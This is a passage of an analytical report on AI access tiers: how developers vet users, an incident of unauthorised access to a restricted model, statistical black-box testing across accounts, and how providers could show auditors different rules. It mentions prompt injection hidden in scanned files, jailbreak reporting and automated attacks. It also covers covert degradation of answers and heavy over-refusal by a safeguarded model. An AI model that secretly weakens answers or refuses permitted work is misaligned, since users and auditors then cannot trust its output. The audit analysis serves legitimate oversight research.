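Developers can enforce some security conditions but have to rely on the customer's declaration for others. For Red Team Access, an organisation declares that it runs background checks and uses devices it controls. But Anthropic's API console keeps a workspace inactive if its settings don't meet the tier's requirements. For example, until 15 December 2026, Defense Access works there only with API keys that expire within seven days. After that date, it won't work with API keys at all.

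Anthropic's instructions are less clear for the upper tiers. The help page tells Red Team applicants to declare that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but its console instructions say that Red Team Access requires API keys to be turned off. The first rule may be meant for customers on other platforms. An auditor would need Anthropic to explain where each rule applies before treating an active key as a violation.

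### Keeping and losing access

Approval lasts only while the user meets the conditions. An individual who turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key can lose Daybreak access. To get it back, the user has to fix the account, verify their identity again and go through another review. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

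Neither company's help pages give a schedule for renewing approvals. Without regular renewal, a testing firm could lose its accreditation and keep its tier until someone noticed. The developers may run periodic reviews that they don't advertise, so an auditor would have to ask them whether this gap exists.

At least one known problem has affected admission itself. OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told those users to apply again under current requirements. It apologised for what it called its own error. OpenAI didn't explain in its notice whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification, but removing access suggests that it no longer trusted the original checks.

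### How approved access spreads

An approved organisation's administrators can add users themselves, as described in Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, without a new application for each person. In Anthropic's two upper cyber tiers, they may add only members of the team named in the application. Anthropic can count the accounts, but the employer can judge much better who belongs to the team. Anthropic would also count two colleagues who share a login as one user.

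Even with strict login rules, an intruder may get in with stolen credentials. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a government-ID check for organisations using its API and let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*) that verifying accounts wasn't enough because criminals could take over a machine that was logging in and hijack its credentials. A hardware key defeats many attempts to steal a password, but it offers less protection if an intruder controls a computer where the approved user has already signed in. The developer therefore also has to watch for unusual activity.

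A customer can link up to ten Amazon or Google cloud accounts or projects to its Anthropic organisation by running a command that shows it administers them. It can link a new one later without applying again. An auditor who looked only at accounts held directly with Anthropic would miss the users of these linked accounts and projects.

The rules also vary between clouds. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos requests and answers for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Its cyber programme also requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support. For now, the programme is available on Bedrock only to organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention. Anthropic will therefore have less material for investigating misuse by these customers.

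Security vendors can spread access much further. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would let companies including IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its models into security products and managed services. By September, partners were announcing more than 35 such products and services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Ordinary Daybreak customers are still not allowed to resell or embed their access. OpenAI directs those who want to serve outsiders to a separate partner programme, so an auditor who finds a resold service has to check which agreement the seller signed.

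ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that Anthropic also expanded access to Mythos 5 through cybersecurity partners. Under Anthropic's current rules, a vendor can apply to offer a managed service, in which the vendor's staff operate Claude and review the work before the customer receives it. A vendor with Defense Access can also apply to sell a product that customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. In both cases, an officer of the company has to sign off.

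A vendor's customers don't go through the developer's admission process. This matters more if they can make the model do something new than if they only receive a finished report. An auditor would therefore have to test the product as well as read the vendor's application for access. For example, a customer might be able to steer a code scanner with instructions hidden in the files it scans, even though the product has no box for typing prompts.

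### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates this to the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that one member worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic and that the group had used the model continuously since its release. The group still had access at the time of the report but, according to Bloomberg, hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

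Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. That finding doesn't establish what the group did with the model. An investigator would need records of the group's requests to determine that.

According to the published account, the group hadn't tricked Anthropic into admitting it as a Glasswing partner, so stricter vetting of partners would have done little to stop it. The failure involved another route to the less restricted model, in particular the access people have because they work for the developer or its suppliers. These people may never appear on a customer list, so an audit limited to customer applications would miss them.

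### The complaint from excluded researchers

Vetting can also keep out people who would use the access well. OpenAI won't approve accounts in regions where it doesn't offer Daybreak. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access, so a freelance researcher who develops exploits for legitimate testing has no ordinary way into either tier. For biology, OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is open only to select institutions with service agreements, although OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can significantly hinder some researchers doing beneficial work.

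Some users of OpenAI's community forum complain of unexplained refusals. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says that Anthropic's programme accepted them at once, while OpenAI's rejected them after Persona had confirmed their identity. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reports losing approved access because of an error by OpenAI and then failing the new check. Nobody has verified these posts, and the two companies may simply have different criteria. But the complaint is consistent with OpenAI's guidance, which says that support staff can't override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it.

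A refusal can matter most during an attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Hugging Face's responders couldn't use frontier models during their incident, a gap he thinks Daybreak Blue fixes. But it would help only teams that are approved in time. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks and says that high demand is making reviews take longer, so a company that applies on the day of an attack is unlikely to get access in time to respond.

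The developers reply that they are trying to widen access. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water systems, local governments, open-source maintainers and others with few security resources. It counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. While it reviews applications for its upper tiers, it gives applicants a lower tier if they qualify for it. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

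These measures should help organisations that can't afford access or need only defensive tools, but money doesn't help someone who lives in an unsupported region or whose passport the verification system keeps rejecting. Wybitul suggests temporary manual approval for people who face structural barriers, which addresses those cases more directly. Manual approval would take reviewers' time, and impostors could try to persuade the reviewers, so the developer would need to record why it made each exception.

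### Judging one admission decision

Suppose Anthropic has given Red Team Access to a small testing firm and an auditor wants to know whether it was right to do so. The auditor would need:

1. The admission rules in force on the day of the decision. These can change quickly: OpenAI first said it would require hardware keys from 1 September, then gave existing individual users until 1 October.
2. The application and the terms the firm accepted. Applicants can download both, so the auditor could compare the firm's copy with Anthropic's.
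3. The results of the identity and business checks, including which details the verification company compared with which documents.
4. The firm's registration record, its testers' certificates and its redacted report or client reference, with a note of how the reviewer confirmed each one.
5. The reviewer's reasons, and any earlier refusals. A firm that changed its account of its work between two applications deserves a closer look.
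6. The users, workspaces and cloud accounts that received access, with dates, and any approval to serve customers. The auditor could compare the users with the team named in the application.
7. Proof that the firm had the required security controls, and a record of any later warning, review or removal.

To check whether the firm then stayed within its authority, the auditor would also need written permissions from the firm's clients and a record of the systems the firm tested. Anthropic could have made a sensible decision on the evidence it had, even if the firm later attacked a server without permission.

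An auditor needs the same kind of file for a refusal. After a Daybreak refusal, the applicant might have only a message saying that either OpenAI couldn't verify their identity or their account was ineligible. OpenAI would have to tell the auditor which reason applied and which check produced the result.

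## What can outsiders find by testing the model from different accounts?

Outsiders usually can't see a developer's admission files, but they can compare the model's answers to requests from different accounts. This is called black-box testing because the tester sees only what an account holder sees. A few prompts are enough to detect a large difference between two tiers, but detecting a small one can take thousands. Even when a difference is clear, testers can't tell from the answers what caused it.

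### The paired test

In a paired test, a tester sends the same prompts from accounts in two tiers and compares the results prompt by prompt. Both accounts should be tested on the same date, on the same product surface, and with the same model unless the tiers offer different ones. The tester should also start a new conversation for each prompt and keep the reasoning setting the same. In its own comparison of tiers, OpenAI ran every model at its highest public reasoning level.

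For each prompt, the tester records whether the account got a refusal, a fallback or an answer. The tester also records how good the answer was, because a model can reply at length without helping. But a better answer doesn't reliably show that a tier has looser rules. In an OpenAI evaluation of reports on software vulnerabilities, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter reports.

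Models also answer the same prompt differently from one time to the next. The tester should therefore send each prompt at least twice from each account to see how much the answers vary when the rules stay the same.

Getting an account in the vetted tier is the hardest step, and normally requires an approved customer's help. An approved OpenAI customer could run one version of the test alone by sending each request twice, once with the Daybreak setting at `standard` and once at `daybreak_red`. This isolates the effect of the setting, but only for an approved organisation. To check that the setting has no effect for unapproved users, someone without approval would have to request `daybreak_red` and see whether standard safeguards still apply.

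### How many prompts a tester needs

By OpenAI's figures, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced cyber requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Sending ten prompts to each model is enough to distinguish OpenAI's completion rates of 1.5% for Sol and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At those rates, a tester would have about a 99% chance of seeing at most two completions from Sol and at least eight from GPT-5.6-Cyber. Even two against eight is significant at the 5% level on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples.

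For rates that lie closer together, a standard formula gives the approximate number of prompts, n, that each account needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two completion rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 1.5% and 2.0%, the calculation is:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.014775 + 0.0196) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

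With that many prompts, the tester would expect about 162 completions from the standard account and 216 from the Blue one.

The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, so pairing them by prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, Blue completes everything that the standard account completes, plus another 0.5% of prompts. Six differences, all in Blue's favour, would be statistically significant, and about 1,600 prompts would give an 80% chance of finding at least six. But if chance largely determines which requests each account completes, pairing helps little and the tester still needs close to 10,800 prompts.

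Testing usually works better with prompts on which the tiers should differ, which for Blue are defensive requests such as malware analysis. If the model completed 60% of those requests on the standard account and 90% on the Blue account (invented figures), 29 prompts per account would be enough to detect the difference.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its evaluation exactly, because OpenAI published only a few example prompts. It also didn't state how many prompts it used, so the gap between 1.5% and 2.0% may amount to very few requests (two, if there were 400 prompts). An outsider who writes new prompts can check whether GPT-5.6-Cyber completes far more requests than Sol, but can't confirm the 95% figure.

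Sending thousands of attack requests may also change which rules apply to the tester's account. GPT-6 Astra refuses more dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged, and OpenAI could easily flag a tester who sends that many. The last thousand prompts might then be subject to stricter rules than the first thousand.

### Is the interface serving the model it names?

A tester who compares two tiers also needs to know which model answered. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the interface and from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source.

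Their best method scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they match. If S is the average similarity, the distance between sets A and B is:

distance = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

If one model produced both sets, an answer should resemble those in the other set about as much as those in its own, so the distance between the sets should be close to zero. The tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time to see how large it can get by chance alone.

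Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts and ten answers to each. They altered the models by watermarking their text or by quantisation, which saves money by storing the weights less precisely. The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change. In a harder version that compared individual characters, it caught swaps within the Llama family about three quarters of the time and all other swaps between different models every time. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

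Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can make the reference set. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted models, a tester would have to use answers from another account or an earlier date. The tester could still use this comparison to check what a developer has said about its weights, without sending any attack requests. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so the test should find no difference between them on harmless prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber should differ even on harmless prompts, since Gao and colleagues found that training a small Llama model on code detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. A difference wouldn't prove that the weights differ, though, because hidden instructions to the model can also change its answers.

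Smaller or occasional substitutions are harder to find. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced 20% of a model's answers with answers from a quantised version. The equality test then flagged a difference about as often as it would by chance. They also trained classifiers to identify which version had written a text, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time.

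False alarms are also possible. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random choice switched off and compared the answers with those from their own copies of the models. None matched exactly, probably because services run the same model on different hardware and software.

Log probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next word-piece, give a stronger signal. But to use them, a tester needs a service that returns them and a reference copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface returned them for the top 20 candidates and Anthropic's returned none.

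*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to sell access to well-known models. It combines an equality test with fingerprinting, in which a tester identifies a model from its characteristic answers. At one reseller, the equality test distinguished the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 from the official ones on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

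*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) aims to make such tests cheaper and more powerful, using 16 models from ten families. It covers both complete substitution and mixed routing, where the reseller sends only some requests to another model, and it estimates that share. The estimate would be useful for auditing access tiers because a service with fallback also mixes two models. But fallback depends on the topic, so a tester who sent only harmless prompts might estimate the share at zero.

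### Counting Fable's fallbacks

Anthropic discloses Fable's fallbacks, so a tester can count them directly rather than infer them statistically. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a different signal for each type of interface. The apps show the user which model answered. The API returns a refusal with a category, or records the fallback in its response if the developer has turned that option on. Some other interfaces add an event to the session log.

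Counting how often a model falls back to another model can reveal more than comparing scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, over 445 trials each. If the trials are independent, that gap is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. But about 93 of Fable's trials fell back to Opus 4.8, so its safeguards clearly intervened.

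The 5.1 models gave a similar result on Terminal-Bench 4.0. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable, with a standard error of about two points each, and concludes that the gap is real. Those figures alone don't quite establish this, since the gap is about 1.8 times its standard error and the usual threshold is 1.96. The conclusion is probably right, though, because Anthropic could see which tasks had triggered safeguards and attributed the gap to the safeguards.

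Outside evaluators had to decide how to score an answer that Fable didn't write. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes what several of them did in June 2026:

- Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of tasks in its index fell back to Opus, and included Opus's answers in Fable's score.
- Vals AI published one score with Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable got 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second. Opus had therefore supplied about 38 percentage points.
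- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35% of them. Claude Code, the tool they used, recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log event, so someone who read only the answers could have missed it.
- ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests, because Anthropic would have kept its private questions for 30 days.

A score that includes fallbacks reflects what the public can use, while a score based only on Fable's own answers is better evidence about the underlying model. A tester who wants to know which rules applied should publish the number of fallbacks with either score.

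Separating answers by the model that produced them matters even more in security tests. According to paddo, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports a test in which an automated attacker targeted the model's coding work. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable answered itself. In a test with a stronger attacker, every successful attack came through a fallback answer. Without labels showing which model answered, a tester would have attributed Opus's failures to Fable.

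### The limit users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched on 9 June with another restriction, which Anthropic had planned to apply without telling users. When a user asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Anthropic would make Fable less effective rather than send the request to another model. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training.

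Anthropic had disclosed this limit only in the system card, which gave the topics and methods and noted that users would not see the safeguard. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The launch post's description of the classifiers left out the limit, so anyone who relied on that description would have had an incomplete list of the rules.

People found the limit by reading the system card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that criticism began within hours of the release and centred on one paragraph in a 319-page document. Anthropic said it was concerned that AI developers might build powerful systems without adequate safeguards, and that its terms alone wouldn't stop those most willing to break them. Critics replied that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't.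 Interconnects asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier and a visible downgrade, as it did for other topics.

Anthropic soon apologised, telling Goldman that it had made the wrong trade-off. In a follow-up post quoted by the blogger Willison, it said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the original description in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. The restriction remained. Because the current card no longer contains the passage that caused the dispute, an auditor who wants to know what the stated rules were on 9 June needs a saved copy.

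Testers would probably have taken much longer to find the limit. At 0.03% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about three affected ones, and a weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. A tester who already suspected the topic could have compared Fable's answers with those from an account without the limit. If the limit reduced the share of tasks solved from 60% to 50% (again invented figures), the tester would need about 385 tasks per account, by the formula above. The tester would then know that something had lowered the quality, but not that Anthropic had done it on purpose.

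There is a reasonable security argument for hiding a restriction, since someone who sees a block can keep rephrasing the request until it gets through. But hiding the restriction also keeps honest users from knowing which answers to trust, and testers can't count how often it is applied. Access tiers can work without this secrecy, and Anthropic has already restricted cybersecurity and biology requests without it.

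### Fable's apparent decline in July

After the export controls ended, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, and some users thought it had become worse. paddo later wrote that an outside benchmark, BridgeBench, had revealed the cause within a day: the weights were the same, but a classifier was "quietly" routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

The part about fallback is probably right. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the June and July versions on two of Mercor's own benchmarks:

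| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software work: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Software work: debugging from system data | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all the loss was in debugging. This fits Anthropic's warning on 30 June that its new cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A general weakening of the model would presumably have affected the professional-services tasks too.

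The scores don't prove that the weights stayed the same, because Mercor's comparison doesn't give the number of tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8. Across the two kinds of software work, Fable's average fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, while Opus scored 45.3%. If Opus did as well on the flagged tasks as on the whole benchmark, fallbacks alone would explain the drop only if about half of all tasks fell back. Fewer would be enough if the classifier mostly flagged tasks that Opus does badly. Fallback logs would settle the question, and an equality test on harmless prompts would help if someone had saved Fable's answers from June.

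Anthropic said the day before Fable's return that it would notify users of blocked requests and send those requests to Opus, so it is unfair to say it did this "quietly". Unlike the limit in June, these blocks were not hidden, though some users may have missed the notices, especially in tools that record them separately from the answer.

### Terms of service and safe harbour

The tests in this section can get a researcher banned. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reviews the policies of seven leading developers and finds that none fully protected outside researchers. Terms of service often prohibited the research itself, for example by forbidding jailbreaks, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. Individual policies may have improved since then.

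Access tiers also make outside testing harder. A bank that ran an outside auditor's prompts through its Daybreak account might break OpenAI's terms on internal use and proxying, even if the auditor only wanted to count refusals. Opening an account under a false identity would be a more serious problem.

Stanford HAI proposes a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who test in good faith won't face bans or legal action. Company policies and guidance from the US Department of Justice already give comparable protection to security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection in AI.

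An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so developers would need some way to identify testers acting in good faith. They could ask testers to register their accounts and report serious findings privately first. Registration would make this kind of audit less reliable, though, because developers would know which accounts belong to testers and could treat them differently.

When Anthropic restored Fable, it opened a narrower channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. This helps researchers who have tricked a classifier, but those who want to compare an ordinary account with a vetted one still need access to a vetted account, which a safe harbour wouldn't provide either.

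### Which of the four claims the tests can support

Paired tests are most useful for checking enforcement. If an ordinary account gets standard safeguards and a vetted one gets fewer refusals on prompts where the stated rules call for a difference, that is good evidence that the rules were enforced for those accounts and models on that day. This assumes that the developer doesn't recognise the tester and apply special rules.

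Testing a few accounts reveals little about the others. Suppose a software error relaxes the safeguards for one ordinary account in 1,000. A tester with ten randomly chosen accounts has about a 1% chance of holding an affected one, however many prompts the tester sends from each. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 3,000 randomly chosen accounts.

A tester can also find gaps in the stated rules. If Fable falls back when asked about a topic that no document mentions, the documents are incomplete. Finding no such topic is much weaker evidence that they are complete, because the tester has to think of a topic before testing it. The June limit was easier to find by reading than by testing, but only because Anthropic had written it down.

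Outsiders can barely check whether a developer admits the right people to each access tier, because they can't tell an impostor from an honest member of the same tier by comparing the model's answers. Testers could submit fake applications, but without the developer's agreement they would be making false declarations.

Testing from different accounts can disprove the claim that no other route to the model exists, but it can't prove it. If a reseller offers Mythos or GPT-5.6-Cyber to anyone who pays, a tester could compare the reseller's answers with a sample from an approved user. A close match would be strong evidence of a leak, provided the test could also distinguish the restricted model from its public relative. Mythos and its public relative, Fable, should give the same answers except where Fable's safeguards intervene, so the tester would need prompts that trigger those safeguards.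 A mismatch would suggest that the reseller was selling something else, but the tester would still know nothing about sellers who don't advertise.

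## Could an auditor be shown different rules from those other users get?

Tests from different accounts are reliable only if the developer treats the tester like anyone else in the same tier. A developer with access tiers already runs software that chooses safeguards for each account, so the developer could give an auditor's account its own rules by making a small change to a list of permissions. This isn't evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so, but an auditor has to rule it out. An auditor can also be treated differently without any deceit, for example if OpenAI flags the auditor's account for sending attack prompts.

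### The indistinguishability argument

Take the function f, which gives the effective rules, and hold every input fixed except the user. An auditor tests a set of accounts A and records f(a) for each account a in A. Now suppose that the developer is really running another function, f′, where:

f′(a) = f(a) for every account a in A, and f′ gives any rules at all to the other accounts.

The auditor's records would be identical in both cases, however many requests the auditor sent. To conclude anything about other users, the auditor needs a reason to believe that the developer couldn't single out the accounts in A.

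The best reason would be that the developer can't tell whose accounts they are. Its systems can respond only to the signals they receive, such as the name on the account, the network address and the history of requests. Let P be the distribution of these signals across the auditor's accounts, and Q their distribution across the other accounts in the tier. For any given prompt:

|refusal rate for the auditor − refusal rate for other users| ≤ d(P, Q)

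Here d is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two groups of accounts look the same and 1 if the developer can always tell them apart. If the developer guesses whether an account is the auditor's or another user's, when each is equally likely, it can be right at most (1 + d)/2 of the time. If that maximum is 52.5%, d is 0.05, and an auditor who measures a refusal rate of 98% can conclude that the rate for other users is at least 93%, ignoring sampling error. If the developer can always guess right, the auditor's measurement puts no limit on the rate for other users.

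In practice the auditor can't calculate d, because only the developer knows which signals it collects. The prompts themselves can also identify an auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which presents a method for checking which model an interface is serving, warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed prompts and send only those to the model it claims to offer. Test prompts should therefore resemble ordinary traffic, which is difficult when the auditor is testing requests that ordinary users rarely send.

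### Research on manipulated audits

Most research on this problem concerns fairness, for example whether a lender's model approves two groups of applicants at similar rates. The models in these studies give yes-or-no answers, which are much easier to analyse than free text. A classifier's decision to block or allow a request is also a yes-or-no answer, so some of the results apply to access tiers.

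A company is fairwashing if it shows auditors a compliant system while its users get a non-compliant one. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor who relies only on a special interface provided by the company can't detect manipulation if the altered answers meet the fairness threshold. The proof assumes that the company knows the questions and the fairness measure and can change any answer.

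One remedy is to check the audit answers against a second source that the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as the website that ordinary users see. In one simulation, a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 gave women the favourable answer 24% as often as men, well below the required 80%. The simulated company passed the audit by changing about a third of women's unfavourable answers on the audit interface. Checking 127 cases against the second source exposed the manipulation about 70% of the time, although the auditor had to infer gender from first names and got about 6% wrong. This check works only if the company doesn't recognise the auditor on the website too.

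An auditor with no second source may still know roughly what honest answers look like. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) show that this knowledge is useless if the company also has it, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor therefore needs a private set of examples with known answers. The result assumes the worst case for the auditor, in which the company receives all the questions at once and recognises them as an audit. It also assumes, in the auditor's favour, that the auditor's expectations are accurate enough never to condemn an honest company. By the same reasoning, a published set of attack prompts would be a poor test of a tier's safeguards, because a developer could prepare for them.

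*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers companies that answer truthfully during an audit and change the model afterwards. It calls an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for any new model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The method requires the auditor to know what class of model the company uses. Random questions don't always make an audit manipulation-proof. In one example, the auditor asks about half the members of a group, and the company can then change the gap between groups by up to 50 percentage points by changing its decisions about the other half.

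Choosing the questions carefully may not help either. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no strategy beats random sampling. They also assume truthful answers during the audit, so neither paper covers a company that keeps separate rules for auditors. But a permissions list is just as flexible, since a developer can assign any rules to any account, whatever rules the other accounts have. Without other information, an auditor can probably do no better than sample accounts at random.

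*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit designed to hide from the company which answers the auditor looks up. The company first fixes its answers to a large set of candidate questions. The auditor then retrieves some of these answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of looking up database entries without revealing which ones. The auditor also includes a few check questions whose true answers came from another source, such as the company's public interface.

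Their formula shows how this helps. If the company alters m of n answers, the auditor has k check questions, and the company fails to recognise each of them with probability q, then:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

In an ordinary audit with 400 questions, split equally between two groups, the company can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by altering two answers. With five check questions and q = 0.8, the auditor has about a 2% chance of noticing. If the company instead has to answer 2,000 candidate questions without knowing which 400 will count, the paper's bound implies that altering 220 answers would give it a 95% chance of passing. The auditor would then have about a 37% chance of noticing. The bound is cautious, so fewer changes might be enough. In experiments on three datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection.

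A developer could likewise commit to a block-or-allow decision on thousands of prompts. It would still know they were all part of an audit and could apply stricter rules to the whole set. Only the check questions would reveal this, and only if their answers came from accounts the developer treated as ordinary.

According to a 2025 Reuters report cited by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scams without Meta having to check advertisements systematically.

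### Volkswagen's second calibration

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed on certain diesel vehicles to detect emissions tests and turn on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board jointly announced the first notice of violation in the Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. It covered four-cylinder cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

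DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation, with raising questions in 2014 about the emissions of Volkswagen cars in use. Regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests. More laboratory tests would therefore have produced more good results.

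Volkswagen's software reduced the emissions controls in all normal driving, so the researchers who tested cars on the road got the same treatment as any driver. Anyone can similarly test an AI model's public tier from an ordinary account, but an outsider can't test a vetted tier without the developer's approval. The case also shows why a regulator's powers matter, because Volkswagen explained the discrepancy between road and lab results only when the agencies pressed for an answer.

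### Meta's cross-check lists

*Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its content decisions, describes how Meta moderated selected Facebook and Instagram users differently. When Meta's systems or moderators judged that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta normally removed it. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while Meta's staff reviewed it again, sometimes several times. A decision took more than five days on average, and one post waited 222 days. The reviewers could also apply exceptions to the rules, while most users' posts never reached anyone qualified to consider those exceptions.

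Meta didn't publish the lists or tell users that they were on one. A tester with unlisted accounts would have seen Meta enforce its ordinary rules, with no sign that others existed. The difference became visible in one case, when Meta removed a post that an unlisted user had shared but applied an exception for news reporting to the same post on a page run by the broadcaster Al Jazeera, which was on a list.

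According to the Oversight Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, Facebook (now Meta) didn't mention its cross-check programme when it referred Donald Trump's suspension to the Board. It did so only after the Board asked whether his page or account had gone through ordinary moderation. The company later told the Board that it couldn't compare error rates because cross-check covered only a "small number of decisions", then admitted that it shouldn't have used that phrase. It completed, on average, fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day. The Board concluded that the team responsible for informing it had "not been fully forthcoming".

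The Board's involvement also changed how Meta treated some users, because Meta added people to cross-check when the Board selected their appeals. Meta may have had a harmless reason, since it later described a category for content under review, where a moderator's intervention might disrupt a pending decision. But those users were no longer treated like ordinary users, so an auditor studying their accounts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about everyone else.

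For its full review, the Board sent Meta 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully and 11 partly, and left five unanswered. It also disclosed "technical corrections", a separate mechanism that blocked some enforcement altogether about a thousand times a day. An auditor who asked only about cross-check could have missed it. The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta said it would adopt 11 fully and 15 partly, was still assessing one, and would take no action on five, according to a March 2023 update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), a post by Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs.

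### Identity checks and secret testing

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest that auditors avoid being recognised on a company's public website by changing their network addresses and imitating ordinary users. Neither method would work well in a vetted tier. An auditor who kept changing addresses would lose API access to GPT-6 Cyber under OpenAI's default network restrictions, and individual applicants have to show government ID, so they can't stay anonymous. In the earlier inequality, strict admission pushes d towards 1 for any auditor who applies openly.

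Exempting auditors from the checks would give impostors a way in and make the exempt accounts identifiable. A regulator legally allowed to use a cover identity would still need a plausible organisation behind it. To meet Anthropic's requirements for a small testing firm, the regulator would have to start building a business history and a record of client work long before the audit.

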